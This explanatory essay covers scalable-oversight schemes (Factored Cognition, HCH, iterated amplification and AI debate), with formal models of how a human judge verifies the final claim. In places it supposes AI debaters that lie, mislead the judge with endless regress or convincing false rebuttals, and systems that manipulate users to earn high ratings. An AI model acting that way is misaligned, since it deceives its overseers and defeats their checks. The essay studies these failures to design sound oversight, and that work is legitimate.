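# Can a human judge verify the last step? The claim that is not broken down further in Factored Cognition and debate

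## What does the human do in Factored Cognition and in debate?

Factored Cognition and AI debate are related proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that its supervisors could not do themselves or evaluate directly. Factored Cognition means solving or checking a hard problem by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge, who is human in the original proposal, decides which of them wins. A person still makes judgements in both schemes, but these are supposed to be much smaller than the original question.

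Training an AI system requires a way to tell good output from bad. In Go, the rules determine who wins. A person training a simulated robot to do a backflip cannot steer it through the movement herself, but she can recognize a good backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares tasks like the backflip to the complexity class NP, the problems whose answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. The paper also describes harder tasks, in which the answer may contain a flaw so subtle that a person misses it even when given an explanation.

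*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Economic policy could be judged by growth some years later, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late. The usual alternative is a proxy, such as user satisfaction. User satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well until a system optimises hard for it, at which point manipulating users may be the easiest way to get high ratings. The difficulty remains with better models. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the full output of an autonomous AI agent as very hard even for an expert to judge directly, and still counts debate among the primary approaches.

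### Splitting the question

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, the non-profit that did much of the early work on the idea, starts with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. The thought experiment then gives each copy 100 copies of its own, and so on. The open question is which problems would remain out of reach no matter how many levels of copies were added.

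In a May 2018 presentation, Ought described a version for real participants. Each person gets one question in an isolated workspace, where she can take notes, ask sub-questions or reply. A different person answers each sub-question in the same way, which creates a tree of questions under the first one. For instance, someone multiplying two large numbers can ask for a few smaller products and add up the results. This scheme can run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, it fails because people working in short, separate stretches could not put together the right procedure.

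Iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal, turns the same structure into a training method. A human expert receives a question and picks a helpful sub-question, which the current model answers. She repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. Training teaches the model to predict the answers that the expert and model produce together, and she then works with the improved model on harder questions. At first the model answers at random, so she is effectively working alone. Later, she mostly chooses sub-questions and decides what the model's answers together imply.

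Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program split up the tasks in place of the human expert, and they say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal case in which training loses nothing. In HCH, a person can pass questions to copies of herself, who can pass questions to further copies, without end. It is a thought experiment that could not be built. Rafael Harth's 2020 *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that an HCH tree could play perfect chess by exploring every possible continuation, but that no model trained by iterated amplification could do the same.

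### Following one branch

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification better. In its basic form, it is a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument out of the enormous number that bear on the question, and nothing about beaches, Alaskan summers or Hawaii. She takes the outcome as evidence about the arguments she did not hear, because each side had every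 reason to pick its best line. The debate ends when one side no longer expects a further statement to change her mind. Her own certainty does not end it, since she may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

This assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question. If the assumption holds, debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat the process. With a range of about a trillion numbers, forty halvings leave a single number. Up to that point the judge has only had to add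 and subtract, and now tests whether that number is prime.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their constructions, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logical circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claimed for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The judge in this theorem is a program that looks up the gate in a logic table, so it cannot misread what it checks. A human judge of an ordinary argument has to interpret a sentence instead, and may misread it.

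Sometimes the last claim is easy for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coder that submits a large, complicated change to a piece of software, and a second AI system that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), and claims that the library does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one running in production. The judge now only has to find out which version is in production, which she can do in a moment without reading the code.

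### What counts as an explanation

The example ends well partly because its last claim is a fact that someone can look up. Many disputes are instead about whether a conclusion follows from facts that both sides accept. To treat both kinds of dispute the same way, Harth describes more exactly what the debaters hand to each other in *Factored Cognition*, a sequence of essays he began in November 2020. The sequence contains the fullest statement of the argument about the human's last check.

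An explanation for a statement *s* is a list of statements (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁). The first *n* are premises, and the last, the implication statement, is always "*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ imply *s*". If every statement in the list is true, *s* must be true, so anyone who rejects *s* has to reject at least one statement in the list.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes fits this form well. The top statement is the theorem. Its explanation has one premise, "for any finite list of primes, there is a prime that is not on the list", and an implication statement that the theorem follows from this premise.

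The premise needs an explanation of its own. Take any finite list of primes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, multiply them together to get *P*, and let *q* = *P* + 1. Then:

- *q* has at least one prime factor;
- none of the primes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ divides *q*;
- these two statements imply that some prime is missing from the list.

Someone may doubt the middle statement, which also has an explanation: every prime on the list divides *P*, a number that divides both *P* and *q* also divides their difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1. A further implication statement is that these three claims together give the result.

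A common mistake in this proof shows why an opponent must be able to attack the implication as well as the premises. The mistake is to conclude that *q* is prime because none of the listed primes divides it. With the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, *q* is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. The premises and the theorem are true but the inference is invalid, so an opponent who could attack only the premises would have no way to challenge the mistake.

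Harth decided against giving the opponent a special move for denying an inference because he sees no sharp line between implications and other statements. "There are infinitely many primes" sounds like a fact, but it follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it is, strictly speaking, entirely about implications. An implication statement can therefore have its own explanation, like any other statement on the list.

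He also distinguishes a statement from the words that express it. A judge can't understand "None of the primes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ divides *q*" without knowing how *q* was built. She may have to look that up earlier in the transcript, so the length of a sentence is a poor guide to how much she has to take in before she can check it.

### Ideal Debate, move by move

With explanations defined, Harth can reduce debate to a game he calls Ideal Debate, which relates to debate roughly as HCH relates to iterated amplification. The two debaters are arbitrarily capable, and the judge is an ordinary human.

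1. The first debater receives a question in English and gives an answer, together with an explanation for that answer.
2. The second debater points to one statement in the explanation. It may be a premise or the implication statement.
3. The first debater either gives an explanation for that statement, in which case the second debater points again, or declares the debate over. It has to stop after a finite number of steps.
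4. Once it has stopped, the judge tries to verify the statement that the second debater pointed to last, the final statement. If she succeeds, the first debater wins. If she does not, the second debater wins.

The second debater chooses which claim to question, and the first debater decides when the explanation is detailed enough for the judge. In a debate about Euclid's theorem, the second debater might first question the claim that every finite list of primes leaves one out, then that no listed prime divides *q*, and then that a common divisor of *P* and *q* divides their difference. The first debater could stop there if it expects the judge to see that this last claim is true without further explanation. If she is out of practice with divisibility, it should explain that claim too.

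In the holiday debate, the judge weighs two sides against each other, whereas here she decides only whether she can confirm one statement. If she cannot, the first debater loses, even if she is merely unsure. In a reply to a reader, Harth counted a judge who is 80 per cent confident as having failed to verify the statement.

This rule affects true and false answers differently. The explanation of a false answer contains at least one false statement, and so does the explanation of each false statement below it. A capable second debater can therefore choose a false statement at every step, and the first debater wins only if the judge becomes confident that the last one is true. If the answer is true and the explanations are honest, the final statement is true, but the judge still has to recognise that. The second debater doesn't need to find an error and can steer towards the statement the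 judge will find hardest to confirm. A cautious judge will therefore reject some correct answers, which seems the better mistake to make if the aim is to keep wrong ones out.

Harth's idealisation leaves out several problems that a working system would face. Words can change meaning between moves. Real debaters start out weak. The first debater might subtly mislead the judge, and an opponent who can only point cannot warn her.

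### One check or many

In Ideal Debate the human acts once, at the bottom of a single path, after the two AI systems have chosen every explanation and every turn on the way there. In less idealised debates the judge does a little more. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification &amp; Debate*, she should end the game against a debater who changes the subject when challenged, and should let the result on the last sub-question decide the whole debate. The argument might still fail somewhere else, but the critic was free to attack any part of it. If a strong critic chose this step and could not show a flaw, the judge has reason to believe that it would have done no better on the others. She has much less reason to believe this if the critic is weak.

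In HCH, the human at each node of the tree has to find useful sub-questions and judge what the answers imply, while a debate judge at most decides whether a split that someone else proposed is valid.

In practice, both schemes would use little human time. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. Christiano and colleagues train a model to imitate how the expert picks sub-questions and combines answers. A model imitating the person would then do most of the checks. Training on many of her verdicts can average out her random mistakes, but if she regularly accepts a certain kind of bad inference, the model will learn to accept it too.

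## Why must the judge at some point check a claim that has not been broken down?

An Ideal Debate has to end after finitely many steps, which leaves the judge with a final statement that nobody has explained. Harth stresses this in a later essay of his sequence because he thinks Factored Cognition is hard to understand for anyone who pictures it as endlessly splitting a problem. In his view, Ideal Debate and HCH both contain a step that is "by definition non-decomposable". In Ideal Debate, the judge performs this step by checking the final statement, while in HCH it is what a person does with the answers to her sub-questions.

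### Why the splitting has to stop

Suppose the first debater always had to explain its claims further, so the judge never had to accept one unexplained. The comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, include an example of a debater that would do well under this rule. It claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6. Since 3 is one more than 2, it argues, 2 + 2 must be one less than 6.

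The inference is sound, and the error is in the premise that 2 + 3 = 6. But if anyone questions that premise, the debater can derive it in the same way from 2 + 4 = 7, and that from 2 + 5 = 8. A judge who checked only inferences would approve every step and never find the error. If the debater has to stop somewhere, it must leave a claim such as 2 + 10 = 13 without further argument, and the judge can reject that claim.

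So a finite debate must end with a check by the judge, and debates should be finite. Harth makes the stronger claim that the final statement is "by definition non-decomposable", because the first debater would have split it if that were possible. But a debater gains nothing by splitting a claim that the judge can already verify. In the debate about primes, the claim that a common divisor of *P* and *q* also divides their difference has a short explanation: if *P* = *a* × *m* and *q* = *a* × *n*, then *q* − *P* = *a* × (*n* − *m*). A judge who remembers her school algebra doesn't need this explanation, so the debate can end at a claim that would have been easy to split. The model shows only that nobody split the final statement in this particular debate.

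Harth's reason does hold when an honest and arbitrarily capable first debater loses. If an explanation existed that led to statements the judge could verify, the debater would have given it instead of stopping at a statement she cannot verify. The final statement may still have explanations, but none that help this judge. How often people run into such claims depends on how their minds work, so we cannot work it out from the rules of the game.

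### Statements, difficulty and debate trees

Harth's formal model starts with a set *S* of all the statements that a particular person would recognise as statements, and a function *d* that gives each one a positive number, its difficulty for her. Difficulty measures how hard it is to verify that a statement is true, not how hard it is to understand. "For any finite list of primes, there is a prime that is not on the list" is easy to understand but has a high difficulty for someone who has never seen a proof.

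Implication statements are members of *S*, so they have difficulties too. This matters when the first debater chooses between explanations, because simple premises are of little use if the judge cannot see that they imply the conclusion.

Only comparisons between difficulties matter, so Harth sets the difficulty of the hardest statement the judge can verify at 1. If the judge can verify every statement up to difficulty 40 on another scale, dividing all the difficulties by 40 gives the same model.

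The next object is the debate tree, which is the first debater's full plan. Since the debaters are arbitrarily capable, the first one can decide before the game starts how it would respond to anything the second might point to. The plan has to meet three conditions:

- At the top is a single statement, the answer to the question.
- Everything below the top is an explanation of some statement above it.
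- No statement has more than one explanation in the tree, although many others may exist outside it.

Some statements in the tree have no explanation. If the second debater points to one of these, the first debater ends the debate. The smallest possible tree contains only the answer, which amounts to declaring it self-evident.

Once the tree is fixed, only the second debater has choices left. It picks a path from the top down to a statement at which the debate ends. The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its final statement, since the judge has to verify nothing else. The second debater wants her to fail, so it takes the hardest path in the tree. The first debater knows this and picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. For an answer *a*, the difficulty that the judge ends up facing is therefore

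*v*(*a*) = min over trees *T* for *a* of [ max over paths *p* through *T* of *d*(*p*) ].

An honest first debater can win if *v*(*a*) is at most 1. Harth assumes at this stage that the first debater makes only true statements, so the formula doesn't show whether a lie could also win.

### Two explanations for one answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question has difficulty 9, far beyond what the judge can verify directly, and the first debater knows two explanations for it.

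Explanation A has two premises, with difficulties 0.6 and 0.8, and an implication statement with difficulty 1.4. Explanation B has three premises, with difficulties 0.7, 0.9 and 3.0, and an implication statement with difficulty 0.5. The hard premise in B has its own explanation, with two premises of difficulty 0.8 and 0.6 and an implication statement of difficulty 0.9. No other statement has a useful explanation.

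| The first debater's plan | Where the debate can end | Hardest final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Give no explanation | the answer, 9 | 9 |
| Use A | premises 0.6 and 0.8; implication 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Use B and stop there | premises 0.7, 0.9 and 3.0; implication 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Use B and explain its hard premise | premises 0.7 and 0.9; implication 0.5; then premises 0.8 and 0.6; implication 0.9 | 0.9 |

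Explanation A fails even though it is shorter than B and the judge could verify both of its premises. The second debater points to the implication, and the judge cannot see that the premises are enough. One of B's premises is far too hard for her to verify directly, but once the first debater explains it, every possible ending is at 0.9 or below, so *v*(*a*) = 0.9 and the honest debater wins.

The total amount of reasoning does not affect this. The difficulties of the possible endings add up to 2.8 for A and 4.4 for the full version of B, so B contains more to check overall. But in Ideal Debate the judge sees only one ending, and the debater can lengthen the argument as much as it likes to make the hardest part easier.

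The result also depends on the judge. Someone with more practice in this kind of inference might find A's implication no harder than 0.9, and then A would work for her without further steps.

### Which answers the game can handle

We can also approach the same question from the bottom up. Let *D*(0) be the set of all statements the judge can verify directly, which are those with difficulty at most 1. For each *k* ≥ 1, let *D*(*k*) contain everything in *D*(*k* − 1), plus every statement that has an explanation whose parts, including the implication, are all in *D*(*k* − 1). Let *D* be the union of these sets over all finite *k*.

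In the example, the statements that explain B's hard premise are in *D*(0), so the premise is in *D*(1). B's other members are in *D*(0) and therefore also in *D*(1), so the answer is in *D*(2).

Harth proves that an honest first debater can win with an answer exactly when the answer is in *D*. The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree, which is the largest number of explanations on any path. A tree "works" if all its paths end at difficulty 1 or below. The induction shows that *D*(*k*) contains exactly those statements that have a working tree of depth at most *k*.

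For *k* = 0, the only tree is the statement itself. This tree works if the statement has difficulty at most 1, which is the definition of *D*(0).

Suppose the claim holds for some *k*, and take a statement that first appears in *D*(*k* + 1). It has an explanation whose members are all in *D*(*k*), so each member has a working tree of depth at most *k*. The first debater puts the statement at the top, the explanation below it, and each member's tree below that member. (If two of these trees explain some statement differently, the debater keeps the explanation that needs fewer levels.) Whichever member the second debater points to, the game continues inside a working tree and ends at difficulty 1 or below. The new tree therefore works, and its depth is at most *k* + 1.

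For the other direction, suppose a statement has a working tree of depth at most *k* + 1. If the tree contains no explanation, the statement is already in *D*(0). Otherwise, the part of the tree below each member of the first explanation has depth at most *k*, and none of its paths can end above 1, because the full tree would then contain such a path. So every member is in *D*(*k*), and the statement at the top is in *D*(*k* + 1).

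The theorem describes the outcome of a contest between two very powerful systems without referring to either of them. Harth takes this to mean that debate behaves well in the limit. This good behavior depends on both debaters being as strong as the model assumes. A weaker first debater might not find B, offer A instead, and lose even though its answer is true. A weaker second debater might respond to A by pointing to the premise at 0.8, and the judge would then approve an argument whose critical step she could not have verified. Harth isn't sure whether these two weaknesses would cancel out.

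### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine how large *D* is. If, for one judge, every explanation of a hard statement has an implication with difficulty 2, and nothing makes these implications easier, then *D* is the same as *D*(0) and debate doesn't help her. For another judge, *D* might contain the answer to every question anyone wants to ask. The theorem is true in both cases. It turns the question of whether debate works into a question about *D*, and answering that requires evidence about people.

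Harth suggests looking at how the difficulty of the final statement grows as the original questions get harder. If it levels off below 1, the same judge can judge ever harder questions. If it keeps growing, even slowly, she will eventually reach her limit, and better debaters won't help, since the debaters in the model are already the best possible.

*D* also places no limit on depth. An answer that first appears in *D*(1,000,000) counts as much as one in *D*(2), though a real debate would have to end long before it reached that depth. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, comments under Demski's essay that debates of limited length would need every question to have a verifiable tree of at most some fixed depth. He presumes this is false.

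One fixed number also probably can't represent a statement's difficulty. The function *d* depends only on the statement, but a judge reads the statement at the end of a particular debate. When a reader raised this, Harth agreed that difficulty would tend to rise as a debate goes on, because later statements rely on more concepts from earlier ones. He thinks the first debater can limit this increase by hiding complexity. For example, in a long proof, it might assert that a function with two useful properties exists. If the second debater attacks some other claim, the judge can take the function and its properties as given and may never need to see the pages of work behind its construction.

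This seems right for mathematics, where a short list of properties can replace a whole construction. It is less clear for a dispute about economic policy, where the judge might need most of the background to understand the last claim. The model can allow for this by treating a claim and its context as one statement, and Harth does say that statements are more than strings of words. But then a claim's difficulty depends on how the debaters reached it, so you can't learn much about how the judge would do in a real debate by estimating the difficulty of a claim in isolation.

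A sharp threshold at 1 also hides differences between claims of the same difficulty. A long, routine calculation and a short but subtle inference might both have difficulty 0.9. The judge may get tired during the calculation but probably knows whether she has finished it, whereas she may feel sure of the inference after ten seconds and be wrong. In the model, she succeeds at both because both difficulties are below 1.

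### Why a disputed inference leads to another inference

The first debater could also try to defend explanation A by explaining its implication statement. If the premises are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the answer is *a*, the disputed statement is "*p*₁ and *p*₂ imply *a*". An explanation of it needs new premises *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ and, by definition, a new implication statement, "*t*₁, …, *t*ₘ imply that *p*₁ and *p*₂ imply *a*". The second debater can dispute that statement too, and any explanation of it will contain another implication statement.

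A judge who could verify many facts but no implications would get nothing from debate. Every explanation contains an implication statement, so no explanation would consist entirely of members of *D*(0). *D*(1) would then equal *D*(0), and so would every later set. Debate can extend what she can judge only if she can verify some inferences directly.

The second debater can also force the judge to check an implication that has not been broken down. Whenever the answer needs an explanation, the debater can point to the implication statement, and then to the implication statement in each explanation that follows. The debate has to end at some point, and if the debater keeps doing this, it ends on an implication. The dispute about the software library ended on a fact that someone could look up, but only because the reviewer chose to attack a premise at every step.

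There is a much older argument with a similar structure. Harth's definitions don't draw on it, but comparing the two makes it clearer where the regress stops. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a small piece of Euclid:

- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
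- Z: the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept this statement too, as C. The Tortoise agrees and has him write C down. It then points out that it still needn't accept Z until it has granted D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles then has to add E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

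Carroll published the dialogue in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Nobody published a response during his lifetime, but philosophers now regard it as a classic in the philosophy of logic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The usual lesson, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* also draws, is that you can't reach a conclusion from premises alone. You also need rules of inference, which tell you what follows from the premises.

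In Harth's terms, the list A, B, C is an explanation of Z, with C as its implication statement. The Tortoise could have disputed C, but it grants all three statements and still refuses Z. In Ideal Debate, the second debater can point to A, B or C, but cannot accept the whole list and then ask for D, so the rules block Carroll's regress at its first step. Anyone who uses the result of the debate still has to infer Z from A, B and C herself, but neither debater can argue about that inference.

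The rules allow the second debater to dispute C and then the implication in C's explanation. Unlike Carroll's sequence, this one can make progress. Each of the Tortoise's hypotheticals only repeats the one before and adds a condition, whereas a real explanation of C introduces something new. If the 1.4 implication in explanation A followed from new premises at 0.5 and 0.7, with a new implication at 0.9, then A would work after all. But if the debater could only restate the disputed implication as a premise, the judge would make no more progress than Achilles.

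A computer that checks formal proofs has its rules of inference built into its program, but a judge who hears an ordinary argument has to rely on her own ability to see that one thing follows from another. At some point she must do this without asking for a further premise.

### Rebuttals in place of checkable parts

In Harth's model, honesty is sure to win only if every possible ending is a claim that the judge can verify. Demski wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* because he thought there might be a case for debate that doesn't need this condition. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if a possible world went badly against a person's values, there would always be a way to explain to her why. Demski similarly assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, which is an explanation of why the argument is bad. The assumption also covers defeaters, so a misleading defeater has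 a defeater too.

In his version of the game, one AI makes a proposal, and the two AIs then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new contribution defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will defeat the new one in turn. An AI earns one point for a convincing defeater, and the other side loses two. Conceding earns nothing. After every turn, the debate has some chance of ending.

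In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill she has found. The first AI tells her to buy a kitten. The second replies that she may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and that she should take donuts to work instead. She finds this convincing. The first AI then says that her friend Sally would take the kitten, and that her colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. She finds this convincing too, and the second AI concedes, with each side having gained one point and lost two.

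Nobody split the argument for the kitten into parts the judge could verify. She judged each reply as it came, and the second reply corrected her mistake about the first.

The penalty is twice the reward because Demski wants a beaten debater to concede rather than try one more trick. Suppose the debate ends after a given turn with probability *p*, and that the opponent always successfully rebuts a false reply if the debate continues. A false reply earns 1 point immediately. If the penalty were also 1, the expected gain would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so it would always be worth lying and hoping to have the last word. With a penalty of 2, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative if *p* is below one half.

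#### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Shah responded by distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis behind Factored Cognition. In the strong version, a human can either answer any question directly or split it into sub-questions herself and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of sub-questions such that:

- the human can verify the answer to every question at the bottom;
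- for every question higher up, she can verify the answer if she assumes that the answers directly below it are correct;
- she never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

HCH and iterated amplification need the strong version because a person has to come up with the splits. Debate needs only the weak version, as long as the debaters can find the tree. Shah later noted that Harth's sequence arrives at the weak version as the condition under which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that an honest debater could not do better by switching strategies. Their formulations differ slightly, since Shah's requires the human to verify every inference in the tree directly, while Harth's allows the first debater to explain an inference that is too hard for the human.

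Shah also gave an informal version of Harth's result. If a finite tree of this kind exists, an honest first debater can state the sub-answers at each level and wait for the opponent to dispute one. Each dispute takes them one level down until they reach something the judge can verify. Demski accepted this only if the opponent has to attack the first debater's claims, because otherwise the debater who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 would much rather put forward its own endless argument and have everyone discuss it. This cannot happen in Ideal Debate, because the second debater can only point to one of the first debater's claims.

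#### What each of them conceded

Shah's original objection to the essay was that Demski's assumption implies the weak hypothesis, and so would not be an alternative to Factored Cognition. He argued that you can build a tree out of the defeaters. To establish an answer, you ask for its best defeater, then for the best defeater of that defeater, and so on. The human must trust that each defeater is the best one, which it will be if both debaters play optimally.

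Demski objected that a person cannot verify that a debater has played optimally, so these trees contain claims she has to accept on faith, which the weak hypothesis doesn't allow. He also objected that a correct answer may have no convincing argument in its favour. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer, but no pattern of defeaters and concessions could establish it. Shah replied that in this case he would want the answer "nobody can know". He eventually realised that he had been using "honest answer" to mean one whose supporting arguments are ultimately free of defeaters. With that definition his tree works, but it no longer covers all correct answers, and he gave up the claim that Demski's assumption implies the weak hypothesis.

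Demski gave up his case for the unusual scoring. Shah pointed out that it could make matters worse because the first debater might lie and the second might stay silent to avoid losing two points if its truthful objection met a false but convincing reply. He also argued more generally that if every argument, even a true one, has a convincing rebuttal, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Debate therefore needs at least some true arguments that nobody can convincingly rebut.

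Demski was reluctant to assume this. He thought it safer to suppose that for any claim, some string of words would talk a person out of it. He hoped that the misleading strings would be harder to find during training than the honest ones. He admitted that it would be hard to gain confidence in this, and that spelling out the argument had made him trust debate somewhat less. In a note added to the essay, he agreed that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. The exchange did not overturn the assumption about defeaters, and he still thought that some form of debate might work on that basis even if the stronger claims of Factored Cognition turned out to be false.

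The assumption is harder for a judge to meet than it may seem. One commenter imagined a debate in which each rebuttal takes twice as long as the one before, going from ten minutes to twenty, forty and eighty. Each time, the debater convincingly explains why the previous rebuttal sounded right but was wrong. The judge could run out of time before hearing the last rebuttal.

Another commenter pointed out that a person can recognise a bad argument only if someone can describe the flaw simply enough and she can see that the description fits the argument. Armstrong's conjecture covers only the description. When the second AI says that a kitten would limit the judge's choice of flats, she still has to decide whether this is a good enough reason not to buy the kitten. The first AI can try to change her mind with another reply, but then she has to judge that reply in the same way.

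## Why do some claims resist being broken down?

Debate can only help the judge with claims in *D*, which are those that some explanation eventually reduces to statements she can verify. A single working debate tree shows that a claim is in *D*, but to show that it isn't, you would have to rule out every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of. This is occasionally possible, as in the example of Plato's lunch. More often, we only know that people have looked for a good decomposition and haven't found one.

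A better debater might still find a decomposition that everyone has missed, but only if one exists. Claims can be hard to split for at least four reasons: people recognise some answers without knowing how, some evidence consists of billions of observations, some sentences lose their meaning out of context, and some judgements consist of weighing everything together.

### Answers people recognise without knowing how

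On a podcast about AI alignment, Rohin Shah gave the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When Ramanujan faced a very hard problem, he would ask himself what the answer should look like, feel that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), ask himself which one, and have the answer. Shah thought such flashes of intuition didn't sound very easy to break down and would be the hard cases for Factored Cognition.

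Harth answers this objection in *Intuition*, a later essay in his sequence. People usually define intuition as gaining knowledge without conscious reasoning, but that definition covers far more than cases like Ramanujan's. You catch a ball without noticing any calculation of its path. You read 5 × 8, and 40 comes to mind. You feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later, so the proof can't be why you felt sure. Yet nobody cites intuition to justify 5 × 8 = 40, and once you have a proof of the conjecture, you cite the proof instead. Harth concludes that we speak of intuition when we can't explain a result afterwards, however we got it.

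In his view, this makes matters worse for Factored Cognition, because all thinking then consists mostly of hidden steps. He uses the term "cognitive primitives", which he took from another forum user, TurnTrout, for the operations that a person performs in one step and cannot inspect. A computer scientist knows that 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Most other people have to keep doubling, and may split the last doubling, of 512, into 500 + 500 and 12 + 12. A professional chess player sees at once how promising a position is. Ramanujan had a very complicated primitive that suggested solutions to certain problems.

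Since nobody can split a primitive, Harth thinks we can either help people develop new ones or rely on those they have. He has little hope for the first option, because new primitives usually require talent and long experience, and even a fraction of 10,000 hours of practice would be too much. We can choose an expert as the human, but she won't add much to the primitives she starts with. This limit matters especially in HCH, where she must also find the way to the answer.

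A debate judge doesn't need Ramanujan's primitive, because someone else has already found the answer. If his formula is a theorem, it has a proof, and in a proof written out in full, each small step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A judge who can apply the rules can check any of these steps. The proof may have nothing to do with how he found the formula. A commenter on Harth's essay points out that explaining an answer is a separate ability from finding it, and that it would take a lot of extra work to make a calculator explain its answers as well as compute them. In debate, the first debater has to be able to explain the answer, even if the person who found it by intuition can't.

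A chess claim can be explained without the intuition that led to it. Suppose a grandmaster senses that White can force a win. The first debater names a move for White and, for each legal reply by Black, gives the premise that White can still force a win. The implication statement is that these premises cover all of Black's legal replies. The second debater picks a reply, the first debater names White's next move, and they continue until checkmate, which a beginner can verify. If the claim is true, this decomposition exists, but a real debater might not find it because it has to choose a winning move for White at every turn.

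Intuition is a more serious obstacle when the hidden steps are perceptual. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes imagines a blind person who has to identify dogs in photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to go through the image pixel by pixel and explain how to compute edges and other basic features. A sighted judge can verify "this dog has floppy ears" at a glance, without having it broken down, but a blind judge would need an enormous explanation of the same claim.

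Choosing a judge with the right primitives solves this problem as long as some human has them. But an AI system might learn from more examples than anyone could look at, and come to recognise patterns that no human can.

### Evidence from more observations than anyone can read

A claim that rests on a large number of observations can still be broken down. If a debater claims that an archive of a billion photographs contains 40 million pictures of dogs, the opponent can dispute the count for one half of the archive, as in the debate about primes. After thirty halvings, they reach a single photograph. This works because what each photograph adds to the total doesn't depend on what the others show.

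The conclusions we can draw from a body of data are rarely simple totals. Suppose a model has read billions of past records and now makes a forecast. It could list the records as premises, but then the implication statement would be that all of them together support the forecast, which no judge could verify. Giving a judge only the best twenty records might not help either if every record matters a little.

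The debater could instead break down the model's calculation. A neural network computes its output through a vast number of small arithmetic operations, and an opponent could dispute any one of them, as in the logical circuits of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But this would only show that the network outputs this forecast, and the judge wanted to know whether the forecast is right. She could infer that from the network's past success, but only if the new cases are similar enough to the old ones.

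Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way for people to use the lessons of data they could never read. Barnes calls a simplified version of his method imitative generalisation and explains it with dog breeds. The labellers in her example know what dogs are but can't name all the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and a new set without labels in which some huskies stand on grass. A network can do equally well on the labelled photographs by learning what huskies look like or by learning that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky". People find the white-pixel rule absurd, and the method uses this judgement to choose between the two:

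1. Propose a text *z* with instructions for labelling, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible *z* is before they consider the data, and train a model to predict their answers.
3. Show people one photograph *x*, tell them to take *z* as given, and ask how likely a label *y* is. Train a model to predict these answers too.
4. Search for the *z* that maximises log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
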